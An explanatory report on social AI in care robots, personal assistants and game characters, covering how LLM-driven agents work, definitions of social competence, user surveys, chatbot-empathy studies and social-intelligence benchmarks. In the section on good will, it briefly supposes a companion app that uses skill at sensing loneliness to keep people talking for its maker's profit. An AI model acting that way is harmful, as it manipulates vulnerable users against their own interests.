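# Social AI in healthcare robots, personal assistants and game characters: what social competence requires and where it can fail

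## Care robots, personal assistants and game characters: what they are and how they work

A social agent is an AI system designed to interact with people socially, by holding a conversation, responding to a mood or keeping someone company. The term covers care robots, assistants on phones and speakers, and characters in video games. These products were developed in separate industries and for a long time had little technology in common. Since about 2023, many of them have relied on a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained to continue text. LLMs now generate the replies of general assistants, care robots such as ElliQ and a minority of game characters, so these robots and game characters produce their replies in much the same way.

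### A robot, an assistant and a villain

ElliQ is a care robot for older people who live alone, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It stands on a table and has no human face or arms. It looks more like the Pixar lamp than a person, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), with a metal head that turns and lights up, a speaker, a touchscreen, and a button that wakes or mutes it. Like Siri or Alexa, it answers questions, plays music and sets timers. It also starts conversations itself, stores personal details from earlier ones, leads exercise sessions and reminds people to take their medicine. Roboticists call this type of device a socially assistive robot, meaning one that helps through talk, encouragement and company rather than physical work. The New York State Office for the Aging supplies ElliQ to residents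 for free.

The same agency also hands out much simpler machines, Joy for All robotic cats and dogs. These pets move, make noises and respond to touch, sound and light. They do not walk, because people could trip over them, a Florida housing charity explained in WUSF's *How robotic cats and dogs are providing companionship to these Tampa Bay* (2026). Dorothy Perry, a 97-year-old widow on Long Island, has a robotic dog named Buttons. She told CBS News in *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* that she likes its bark partly because people outside think she owns a real dog.

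ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is a general assistant that people can use as a tutor, secretary or confidant. They can type or speak to it, and in voice mode they can interrupt it mid-sentence. To carry information from one conversation to the next, it saves some facts, such as the user being vegetarian, in a list whose entries the user can read and delete. Since April 2025, it can also draw on the user's past conversations more generally.

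A non-player character (NPC) is a game character controlled by software. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its online shooting game. A player who beat him in a fight could recruit him and talk to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini model generated his lines, and ElevenLabs software turned them into speech that imitated the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's consent. Epic has since let people who build their own games inside *Fortnite* create characters that talk in the same way, under rules on what the characters may say.

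### From a remark about a sore back to a question about it

Sandra Cota, who is 79 and lives in the Bronx, told Origo that if she mentions her aching back, ElliQ remembers and later asks how it is. Intuition Robotics may arrange the details differently, but any LLM-driven agent has to go through some version of the following steps before it can ask such a question.

A microphone first records Cota's voice, and a speech recogniser turns it into text. This loses much of what the voice conveyed, since a transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. Some newer voice models take the audio directly and keep more of the tone. Other sensors can add information. ElliQ has a camera, and the Canadian company Realbotix offers a vision module for its humanoid Echo robots that recognises faces, follows a person's gaze and picks out emotional cues, according to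 HuffPost Greece's *Έρχονται τα ρομπότ-σύντροφοι*. In a game, the player may type instead of speaking. The software also has to describe the situation to the model in words or data (the player has half her health left and is holding a red lightsaber), because the model usually doesn't receive an image of the screen.

Next the software assembles the context, which is the text that the model will continue. It typically contains a persona, stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the user's latest words. An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so for each reply the software must supply whatever should influence it.

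The persona is the written description of character, knowledge and manner that the LLM is told to keep to. For a care robot it might call for short sentences, patience and no medical diagnoses; for Vader, menace and ignorance of anything outside his galaxy. It is a separate part from the model. Buyers of an Echo robot choose among four characters, each with its own personality and voice, and can connect the robot to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The same character can therefore speak through different models, with whatever differences in judgement come with them. (Realbotix plans to ship the first 250 robots in the second half of 2027, so this is a design on offer and has no record of use.)

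Memory comes in two forms. Short-term memory is the transcript of the current conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Long-term memory is a store of notes outside the model. One process selects what to record ("Tuesday: lower back hurts"), and another selects, days later, which notes to copy into the context.

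Joon Sung Park and colleagues published an influential recipe for that second decision in *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 LLM-driven characters lived in a small simulated town. Their software gave each stored note a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the note was last retrieved, so it falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.03 after a month. The LLM rates importance from 1 to 10 when the note goes into the store, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measures how close the note is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three to the same range, adds them up and copies the highest-scoring notes into the context. A month-old note about a sore back would score almost nothing for recency, but the software could still select it if Cota said she had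 been lifting boxes.

With the context in place, the LLM writes the reply one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. If C is the context and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then the probability of a whole reply is

P(reply | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The software usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same remark can get different answers. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If the note about the back never reached C, the model can produce a question about it only by chance. It may still produce a question about a bad knee that Cota never mentioned, because such a question is likely in a conversation with a 79-year-old woman.

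The model's output can also contain commands in a fixed format, for example to set a reminder for eight o'clock, phone the user's daughter or follow the player. Ordinary software carries out these commands, but only the ones a programmer has provided for. If a game has no command for sitting down, its Darth Vader character will not sit down, even if he has just said he would. Many products add a runtime guardrail, which checks or blocks output while the system is in use. Output that passes the check goes to a speech synthesiser, a robot's motors and lights, or the game's animation system.

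The user does not have to speak first. Each morning, when ElliQ detects that someone has come into the room, it greets them and asks how they slept and what they plan to do that day, the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Origo. A sensor reading or a clock starts the exchange instead of a remark from the user, and the remaining steps can run as before.

Because these parts work in sequence, failures are hard to diagnose from the outside. If ElliQ never asks about Cota's back again, the speech recogniser may have transcribed the word wrongly, the software may have failed to store it or ranked it too low to retrieve, or the language model may have had the note in its context and not used it. Cota would see the same apparent indifference in all four cases, but only the last is a fault of the language model.

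### Scripts and remote operators

Most game characters still speak from a dialogue tree. A writer composes a line for the character and a short list of replies for the player, and each reply leads to another line, which may depend on conditions such as whether the player has found a key. Three choices at each of six turns give 3⁶ = 729 possible conversations, so writers merge branches to limit the work, and players notice the repetition. The advantage is that the studio can read every line before release. With an LLM-driven character, testers can only check a sample of conversations, because players may say anything to it and its answers vary.

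The robotic pets are also at the scripted end of the range. For example, stroking one on the back triggers a purr. A device with an LLM does not need to use it for every task. A timer is enough for a medication reminder, and it is safer than a model that might fail to give the reminder.

A teleoperated robot may look like a social agent to a patient, but a person supplies the social skill. The AFP report in Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a robot 1.2 metres tall at an Italian hospital that can fetch water for patients and show them the way to their treatment. A doctor who is elsewhere can also use it as a substitute body and speak through it, in which case any tact or mistakes in what it says are the doctor's. Robotics researchers have long used the same arrangement in what they call Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden experimenter chooses the robot's words. Such a study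 can show how people respond to a robot with good manners, but it gives no evidence that a machine can produce those manners itself.

### From PARO to language models

Companion robots existed before robots could converse. Sony launched its robotic dog Aibo in 1999, and it is still in use. A photograph in Newsday's *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) shows a doctor and a nurse playing with the Aibo at their medical school in Kawasaki. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed PARO, a furry robotic baby harp seal, as a therapeutic tool for hospitals and nursing homes. PARO cries for attention and responds to its name, and in early experiments it got elderly residents talking to one another.

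In 2005 the roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić named the field of socially assistive robotics. They wanted to distinguish robots that help people reach a goal through social interaction from robots that lift and carry and from robots that are sociable for its own sake. Researchers went on to build robots that coached stroke patients through exercises and robots with which autistic children could practise taking turns. Under this definition, a coaching robot succeeds if the patient exercises longer or more accurately, regardless of how engaging the conversation is.

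Speech reached the mass market through personal assistants, with Siri in 2011 and Alexa in 2014. These assistants matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands and filled in details such as the time for an alarm. When New York chose the companion robot ElliQ in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, the robot's selling points were already that it spoke first and could refer back to earlier conversations, according to *NY State Gives More Than 800 ElliQ Robot Companions for Elderly* (2022). Intuition Robotics added an LLM to a later version in early 2024, which widened the range of things a user could say and still get a sensible answer.

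The change also made some robots dependent on remote servers. Moxie, a robot for autistic children, got its replies from LLMs running on such servers. When its maker, Embodied, went out of business in 2024, the robots stopped working. Volunteers then wrote replacement server software for the same robots, but it lacked the original's child-safety filters.

### How many people use them

ElliQ has spread slowly in New York. The agency planned to place 834 robots, but a little over 300 people had received one by September 2023, sixteen months after the announcement, according to Fortune (2023). State officials have since told CBS News that 900 are in homes and about 300 people are on a waiting list. That is still the scale of a pilot scheme in a state with several million older residents. Users interact with the robot 41 times a day on average, according to figures in Origo, though an interaction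 can be anything from a "good morning" to a long conversation. Washington State began offering ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, refers to "thousands of homes nationwide" in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026).

The pets are far more common. New York has given them out since 2018. *Paws-itive Companions* (Herndon) reports that by the sixth round of deliveries the total had passed 31,000 and more than 20 other states had copied the programme. Officials now put the total at over 40,000, which is about 44 pets for every ElliQ. The manufacturer, Ageless Innovation (2026), claims more than 750,000 "adoptions" altogether. All these figures count deliveries, and some of the pets are surely no longer used. In South Korea, about 10,000 older people who live alone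 have a Hyodol, a talking doll that looks and speaks like a seven-year-old grandchild.

General assistants have far more users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, though that figure includes everyone who used it, whether for a recipe or for company. LLM-driven NPCs are the hardest to count. Vader appeared for one *Star Wars* season in a game with many millions of players, but only those who found and beat him could recruit him. *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game released worldwide in November 2025, lets players type freely to some of its characters. Such games are still exceptions in an industry that writes most of its dialogue by hand.

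### Who uses them, who pays and what a mistake costs

The person who talks to a care robot is often not the customer. New York's state budget for fiscal year 2023 included $2.9 million for several projects to reduce isolation, including ElliQ and robotic pets, the trade magazine HomeCare reported. In *Testimony of Greg Olsen*, the state agency's director, Olsen (2025), told legislators that the governor's proposal for fiscal year 2026 continued a budget line of the same size. In Tampa, a grant from the insurer Humana paid for the pets. Assistants are funded mostly by subscriptions, advertising or an employer's licence. Games earn money from sales, or from costumes and extras if the game is free. Many players are children whose parents pay.

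Who supervises these systems depends only loosely on who pays for them. A care companion may report missed medicine or a change of mood to relatives through an app, according to the American broadcaster WTOP, and New York's agency can send health and emergency messages through the devices it supplies. Olsen told CBS News that the agency makes sure its partners collect no personal or medical information. That is hard to reconcile with a robot that tracks blood pressure and asks about a sore back, unless he meant something narrower, such as records a fraudster could use. With a general assistant, usually only the user follows the conversation as it happens. A game publisher can monitor millions of sessions for abuse and change a character for everyone overnight, but its monitoring doesn't involve a nurse or relative who knows the individual player.

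These systems differ most in the consequences of their errors. Fortune reported that when a New York woman fell in her television room, the companion robot ElliQ picked up her call for help and dialled her neighbour and then her daughter. If speech recognition had failed, she might have lain there for hours. Companion robots can also cause slower harm. WTOP notes that one that smoothly fills the gaps in a conversation can hide the early signs of dementia from the family. The harm from a personal assistant's mistake depends on what the user relies on the answer for, which may be dinner or a course of treatment. When a game character gets the plot wrong, the player laughs or reloads, but a slur directed at a ten-year-old does real damage, and a recording of it can spread online the same day.

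## What social competence is, and how it differs from seeming sociable

Social competence is the ability to perceive a social situation, infer what the people in it think and feel, and act in a way that suits them and the setting. The robotic cats and dogs that New York hands out have almost none of this ability, yet some of their owners are very fond of them. People can enjoy talking to a product without noticing that it doesn't understand them.

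Psychologists usually call this ability social intelligence. *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 defined it as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations".

### The parts of social competence

*Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) lists six competencies. Five come from a model that psychologists developed and tested on people: social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning and "social creativity", which is the ability to imagine other ways a situation might look or go and is close to theory of mind. The paper adds a sixth, social interaction, in which each side keeps adjusting to the other. For a working product, regrouping these into five parts is convenient.

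Social perception means picking out what matters socially from signals. A care robot would need to notice that a resident who normally chats over breakfast is answering in single words. An assistant that receives only text might need to notice that a user has rephrased the same question three times and stopped saying please. A game character may have to notice that the player has put his weapon away.

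Social knowledge covers facts and norms that apply to people in general, while social memory holds what the agent has learned about particular people. An assistant needs both when a user whose mother died in March asks for Mother's Day gift ideas. It has to know that the day can be painful after a bereavement and remember that the user's mother died. A care robot should know not to announce an incontinence medicine in front of visitors, and remember which visitor is the daughter who collects the prescription. In a game, an innkeeper whom the player robbed last week should not greet the player warmly.

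Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want, know and feel, including false beliefs. If a woman with dementia lays the table for her dead brother, a care robot can make sense of this only by representing her belief that he is alive. An assistant that drafts an email about a merger must track which recipients already know about it. LLM-driven game characters can also fail by using information the character shouldn't have. If the software puts the full state of the game into the context, a guard may accuse the player of a theft that nobody saw.

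A system that understands a person must still decide what to do, and one option is to do nothing. When a resident is crying, a care robot could ask what is wrong, offer to phone her son or stay quiet for a while, and people differ in which of these they would want. A user who tells an assistant that he has just resigned may want congratulations or help with a budget. When a player insults a villain in a game, the villain can threaten the player or walk off, and the better choice depends on whether the player is enjoying the quarrel.

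The remaining part of social competence is adapting over time. A care robot might stop suggesting bingo after a few refusals but keep suggesting the walk that a physiotherapist prescribed, so adapting to people does not always mean giving in to them. An assistant could learn that a user wants two-line answers at work and longer ones at home. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents*, a review of computer systems that respond to feelings, describes the game *Nevermind*, which changes its difficulty according to the player's emotions. The game does this without any conversation, which shows that a program can have one part of social competence and lack most of the others.

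Ana Paiva, a computer scientist who studies social agents and robots, defines artificial social intelligence more broadly. Her definition also starts with perceiving social signals and taking part in interactions, but it adds establishing social relations and showing social responsibility. Mathur and colleagues list only abilities. A system that reads people well and uses what it learns to sell them things they don't need could have all six competencies and still fail Paiva's definition, because it is irresponsible. The narrower definition makes it easier to say that such a system's problem is irresponsibility rather than a lack of skill, since greater skill would only make it more harmful.

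### Four technical difficulties

Mathur and colleagues also name four challenges in building these abilities: ambiguous constructs, subtle signals, multiple perspectives, and agency with adaptation. They searched for research published up to 2023, found 3,257 papers and examined a selection. Much of the work used fixed datasets, artificial material or laboratory conversations, and comparatively little followed an interaction over the hours, days or years that people spend with a companion robot.

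Rapport, tension and friendship are ambiguous because they exist only insofar as people see a relationship in those terms, and people often see the same relationship differently. One theory breaks rapport down into mutual attention, positivity and coordination, but these are just as open to interpretation. If five people watch a recording of a robot talking with a resident, and only three of them see rapport, developers have usually kept the majority answer, so the training data records that rapport was present and omits the disagreement. A larger model would not solve this problem, because such cases have no single right answer. The paper suggests replacing fixed labels with descriptions in ordinary language that can change during an interaction.

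Social signals can be very small. A pause 100 milliseconds longer than a person's usual one can indicate reluctance. Words, gaze and gestures overlap, and sometimes the signal is something missing, as when a resident doesn't return a greeting. Most models learn from what is present in their data, so omissions are hard for them.

Each participant has their own view of the interaction, and these views influence one another. A patient who decides that a hospital robot is nosy will tell it less. The robot then has less information, and its next question may be even clumsier. To avoid this, it would have to track both how the patient feels and how the patient sees it, and update both estimates after gaps of several days. Researchers do not yet know whether one joint model of everyone involved would do this better than a separate model for each person.

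Agency with adaptation means pursuing social goals and learning from the results. A program that draws boxes around objects in photographs can learn by measuring how far each box is from the correct one. An agent trying to build rapport has no comparable measure of error. People seldom tell it how well it is doing, and they may not know what it is trying to achieve, so it would have to learn from hints as slight as a raised eyebrow. A developer could measure how long conversations last instead, but a lonely resident may talk for an hour to a robot that understands her poorly.

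### Manner, feeling and good will

A robot that cheerfully proposes an exercise session when told that someone has died is pleasant but not very socially competent. An assistant that tells a frightened user in one line not to take a second dose and to ring a pharmacist may sound brusque, but it serves him well. Epic's Darth Vader had to be unpleasant to fit the role, and social competence for that character would mean being menacing in a way that players enjoy.

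Competence does not require the agent to feel anything, either. A tired nurse can comfort a patient well while feeling very little, and a friend who feels a great deal can say exactly the wrong thing. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article on chatbots in health care, rejects the claim that chatbots are more empathetic than clinicians on the ground that chatbots are not empathetic at all. Even if that is right, a chatbot's reply may still suit the patient who receives it, and researchers can test this without settling what, if anything, the chatbot feels. (Whether a show of feeling by a machine is dishonest is a separate question.)

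Good will is also separate from social competence. A successful con artist is good at sensing loneliness, remembering details and choosing when to ask for money. The same abilities could help a companion app keep people talking when its maker earns more from longer conversations. Thorndike's words about managing people fit the con artist well enough, but few would say he acts wisely in human relations.

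Some tasks, such as setting an alarm or selling arrows to a player, need hardly any social competence. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents* gives the example of air traffic controllers, who communicate with pilots in a highly analytical and symbolic way. A rough test is whether the right response depends on what the other person thinks or feels. In giving a medicine reminder, it doesn't until the resident says she doesn't want the pill. The robot then has to work out whether she is confused, feels sick or has made a considered decision to refuse. Adding social behaviour to a task that doesn't need it also carries a risk. The same review warns that emotional responsiveness can lead users to expect competence that a system lacks.

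### Why people see social ability in machines

Perceived social intelligence is the social ability that users attribute to a system, regardless of how the system performs on tests. Long before LLMs, people responded socially to much simpler machines. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, studied these responses with colleagues in a series of experiments in the early 1990s. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. In later experiments, which Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed in *Machines and Mindlessness*, people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite to them.

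The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested that politeness. People tend to soften their opinion of someone's work when that person is the one asking. Thirty students worked through a lesson on a desktop computer, took a test, and then read an on-screen evaluation that praised the computer's teaching. Ten rated the computer on the same machine, ten on an identical one in another room, and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. The students seemed to be polite to the computer that had taught them, even though its program had no voice or face and never called itself "I".

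Nass attributed this to evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that used language and responded to what people said was another person, so a machine that does both triggers social habits before the user thinks about it. On his account, other triggers include a voice, a face, displays of emotion and a role that people usually fill, such as teacher. ElliQ has most of these, but not a human face.

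The effect may be less permanent than this explanation implies. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university and found an average score of 5.7 on both machines. She concludes that people may respond this way only to new technology. The original experiment had only ten people per group, so its result could also have been a fluke. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that her participants were polite on both machines because people now assume computers share data online. Her two averages are close to the original polite score and well above 4.5, which fits that explanation, but students in different countries and decades may simply grade differently.

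Evidence on newer machines is mixed. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat LLMs as social actors, because LLMs are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. In the experiment reported in *One size fits all?*, participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. Such experiments record what people do. Nass's participants were polite to a computer but denied treating it socially, so their politeness is poor evidence that they believed it understood them.

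### A survey of 200 Americans

*When Should AI Read the Room?* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half of the participants used a chatbot every day, and 72.5% had never used a robot. They read short definitions, said whether they had ever met a socially intelligent AI agent, rated current systems, judged 12 imagined uses and wrote down any concerns.

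Eighty-nine per cent of respondents said they had interacted with a socially intelligent agent, and 97.2% of those named a chatbot. The definition they had just read made it easy to say yes, because it described social intelligence as recognising, understanding and responding appropriately to human emotions and behaviour, and included a chatbot doing so among its examples.

Participants then rated the most advanced AI agents they knew of on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.95 for the statement that these agents are pleasant and sociable, and 3.57 for the statement that they have social intelligence. The lowest average, 2.94, was for the statement that they act with purpose and follow their own intentions. Many people therefore attributed social skill to a system without attributing a will to it. Those who rated an agent's social intelligence highly also tended to say that it recognises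 emotion (a correlation of 0.64), feels humanlike (0.56) and is pleasant (0.56). These correlations are consistent with people inferring competence partly from manner, but cannot prove it.

The participants also described in their own words what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that one is. Handling the flow of a conversation was the most common answer, at 36%, and 29.5% mentioned recognising emotions. Only 12% mentioned remembering things from one session to the next, which matters a lot in a long relationship. Two people rejected the idea that an agent could be socially intelligent because they thought social intelligence requires inner experience.

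The 12 scenarios combined four services with three types of agent. At home, an agent suggests a break when the user is overwhelmed with work, or raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. In a hospital, it gives directions to someone who looks confused, or monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts staff to severe distress. The agent was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remotely operated robot. Participants had to assume that it performed at least as well as an average human. For each scenario, they rated whether they would seek out the service for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. The researchers reversed the avoidance rating and averaged all three into an acceptability score from 0 to 1.

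Every scenario scored above the neutral 0.5. The fall alert scored highest, averaging 0.74, and the suggested work break scored lowest, averaging 0.58. Scores varied more between services (by 0.15) than between types of agent (by 0.05). Each service had its own setting, stakes and role, so the survey cannot show which of these caused the variation between services.

In all 12 scenarios, people supported the service for others more than they wanted it for themselves, by 0.20 on average. Mathur and colleagues call this the support-adoption gap, and they found no reliable link between its size and how much participants said they knew about AI. A government or company should therefore not treat public approval of care robots as demand for them. The gap is weaker evidence of unease about social AI in particular, because people often support services they don't need themselves. Most people with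 good hearing, for example, would be glad that hearing aids exist for others. The survey included no ordinary service for comparison.

When asked about risks, 36.5% of participants wrote that they had no concerns. The most common worries were reduced human connection and data privacy (16.5% each), followed by over-reliance (14%) and misuse of data (11.5%). Manipulation, wrong answers and weak accountability each appeared in 10% of responses, and 8% of participants feared that users would overestimate an agent's social understanding. People without concerns rated current systems as more socially intelligent than other participants did (3.73 against 3.38 across all eight statements).

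Participants' answers about privacy conflict with what they valued elsewhere in the survey. A quarter had named unprompted help as a sign of social intelligence, and the fall alert was the most acceptable service. Both usually require an agent to watch or listen when nobody is addressing it. If an autonomous home robot kept its data locally, 76.5% would let it use and store speech during an active interaction, but only 23% would allow this continuously. Only 4.5% would allow continuous video from a remotely operated robot with cloud storage.

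### Chatbots rated as more empathic than clinicians

The survey participants knew they were judging machines. Chatbots also do well when readers do not know who wrote a reply. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review in the British Medical Bulletin, collected 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared LLM replies with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of the studies, raters judged at least one chatbot to be significantly more empathic. The reviewers then pooled the 13 studies with suitable data (a slightly different set), using the standardised mean difference:

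d = (mean chatbot rating − mean human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

The result was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the probability that a random chatbot reply scores higher than a random human one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.87 this gives 73%, so the human reply would still score higher in about one comparison in four. Individual results ranged from 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints to −0.99 for a set of dermatology questions, on which the doctors did better.

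These ratings measure how caring a text seems to its reader. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. Howick (2025), a co-author of the review, nevertheless described these measures as validated tools in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article about the review. Length also affects the ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than those of surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also found that longer replies received higher ratings for compassion.

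A single written reply also tests only a small part of social competence. The patient has already put the worry into words, so there is less to perceive. The chatbot has no earlier conversations to remember and cannot see how the patient reacts to the answer. A high empathy rating also does not mean that the medical advice was correct. A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a similar pattern in eight studies, but the British Medical Bulletin review had already included at least two of them, so the newer review is not independent confirmation.

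Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who readers thought had written it. Each of their 1,454 participants read one question from an online medical forum and one reply, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers the truth about who had written the reply and misled others. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The doctors' replies averaged 2.58 when readers thought a doctor had written them and 2.33 when they thought a chatbot had. ChatGPT's wording therefore raised the ratings by about one point, and the belief that a doctor had written the reply raised them by about 0.3.

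Assistants who did not know who had written each reply judged that ChatGPT reassured people more and acknowledged their feelings more, and that the doctors' replies were much more hurried. Those doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, and they may write differently to their own patients. The chatbot's lead may also depend on the setting. Howcroft and colleagues note that another research team studied online emotional-support chats and found that AI-assisted replies lost their advantage entirely once users learned that AI had been involved.

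## How well current systems understand and act in social situations

Empathy ratings measure how much readers like a chatbot's replies, but not whether the chatbot correctly inferred what the person asking believed, wanted or feared. To test this, researchers ask models about stories in which a character has a false belief, score models' role-played conversations, or have people compare two models' replies to the same situation. Recent models do well on many of these tests when the text contains all the relevant information. They are worse at choosing a good response, and worse still at interpreting physical surroundings or facial expressions.

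### Stories about mistaken people

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket. To get it right, a child has to keep Sally's belief separate from the facts, which most children can do from the age of about four.

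LLMs now answer questions about many such stories correctly. But psychologists have been publishing the Sally-Anne story and its variants for forty years, and any large model's training text likely includes many of them. A model might therefore answer "the basket" because that is how the story usually continues. Tomer Ullman (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by making small changes to the stories that reverse the right answer. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but the objection applies to any model trained on the standard stories.

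Some psychologists would drop such tests altogether. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM4AI 2026* that Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford called for this at a workshop in January. He considered generalisation across contexts central to theory of mind, so a model that can handle only one type of story hasn't demonstrated theory of mind.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the story with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, for example tailor and surgeon, and the same four words: bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches. They win if they pick the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on who knows what:

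- If each player knows the other's profession, both should pick "stitches", which suits both trades.
- If only the tailor knows who the partner is, both should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor has to allow for that.
- If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", the only word unconnected with either trade.

Two players choosing at random would both land on the expected word in one game out of 16. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20–30% of games when one player had more information than the other. When neither player had any information, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was told to consider what information its partner had. A common mistake was to treat private information as shared.

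The game used only ten sets of words, and ten of the 14 models came from Google, where the researchers work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, so it may have found the intended link between two professions unusually easily. No people have played the game yet, so it isn't certain that a human tailor and surgeon would settle on "bicycle".

### Acting out a conversation

A model can pass all these tests and still say the wrong thing to someone. In *SOTOPIA* (2023), Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues therefore had pairs of models role-play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller with different prices in mind, over several turns of conversation. GPT-4 then scored the transcript on seven scales, including whether the character reached its goal, kept its secrets and damaged the relationship. This was a big step towards realistic testing, and many later benchmarks copied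 it. But the results depend on how well GPT-4 judges social behaviour, which is close to the ability being tested.

More recent models are still unreliable judges. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 152 pairs of replies for which three experts had agreed on a verdict. A separate human annotator matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, choosing from four possible verdicts, matched it 43–45% of the time. The models' written reasons resembled the experts' in at most a quarter of cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the annotators had studied detailed guidelines and worked examples, while the models' judging prompt described a single example. Still, a benchmark that relies on such a judge could easily rank models in the wrong order.

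### SocialArena

Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training human annotators for their benchmark, SocialArena. It tests role-playing, which means keeping a character's manner, emotional tone and other traits consistent; mental state reasoning, or theory of mind; and behavioural reasoning, which means working out the most appropriate response or action and carrying it out well.

In one scenario, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex left to found a company, which has just raised money. Jamie stayed, and mentions weekends at work and emails at two in the morning. Two anonymous models each write Alex's next line, in one to three sentences. Each must first describe, in Alex's voice, what he thinks is going on in his own mind and Jamie's, using whichever it needs of seven categories: intentions, emotions, desires, percepts (what someone can see or hear), knowledge,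 beliefs and non-literal meaning. At least three annotators then judge the reasoning and the reply separately. For each, they decide whether one model's is better, both are good or both are poor, and must give reasons. The majority verdict counts.

The benchmark covers 15 models, 5,702 scenarios and 17,676 human votes. All three annotators agreed in 39% of cases, compared with 6% expected from random guessing, and all three disagreed in 8%. The longer reply won 51% of comparisons, so length gave almost no advantage. This is a clear improvement on the studies of chatbot empathy, in which length may explain part of the result.

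SocialArena ranks the models by Elo rating, a system devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the usual formula for A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.562 = 0.64. The higher-rated model should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a high rating means that a model beats the others in the arena, even if none of them is socially competent enough for a nursing home.

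OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked first, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, but their scores were so close that the order means little. Each comparison received three votes, so there were at most 5,900 comparisons, or about 790 for each model. With a sample that size, chance alone could shift a model's win rate by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, or roughly 25 Elo points. Rankings also changed with the setting, so a model that does well in arguments may do less well in friendships or romance.

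Small models ranked last. Some models did much worse here than others that match them in science and programming. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving. A few such pairs are weak evidence for that, and the small models' poor results suggest that general ability does help.

### Whether action lags behind understanding

SocialArena's main finding is that models understand social situations better than they act in them. This comes from the annotators' written reasons, which the researchers sorted into 100 themes. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, such as calming a conflict or settling the matter, and the comments on them were mostly negative. Comments on role-playing were more balanced. A model may sound just like Alex and notice that Jamie is worn out, but then offer a pleasant remark that helps neither of them.

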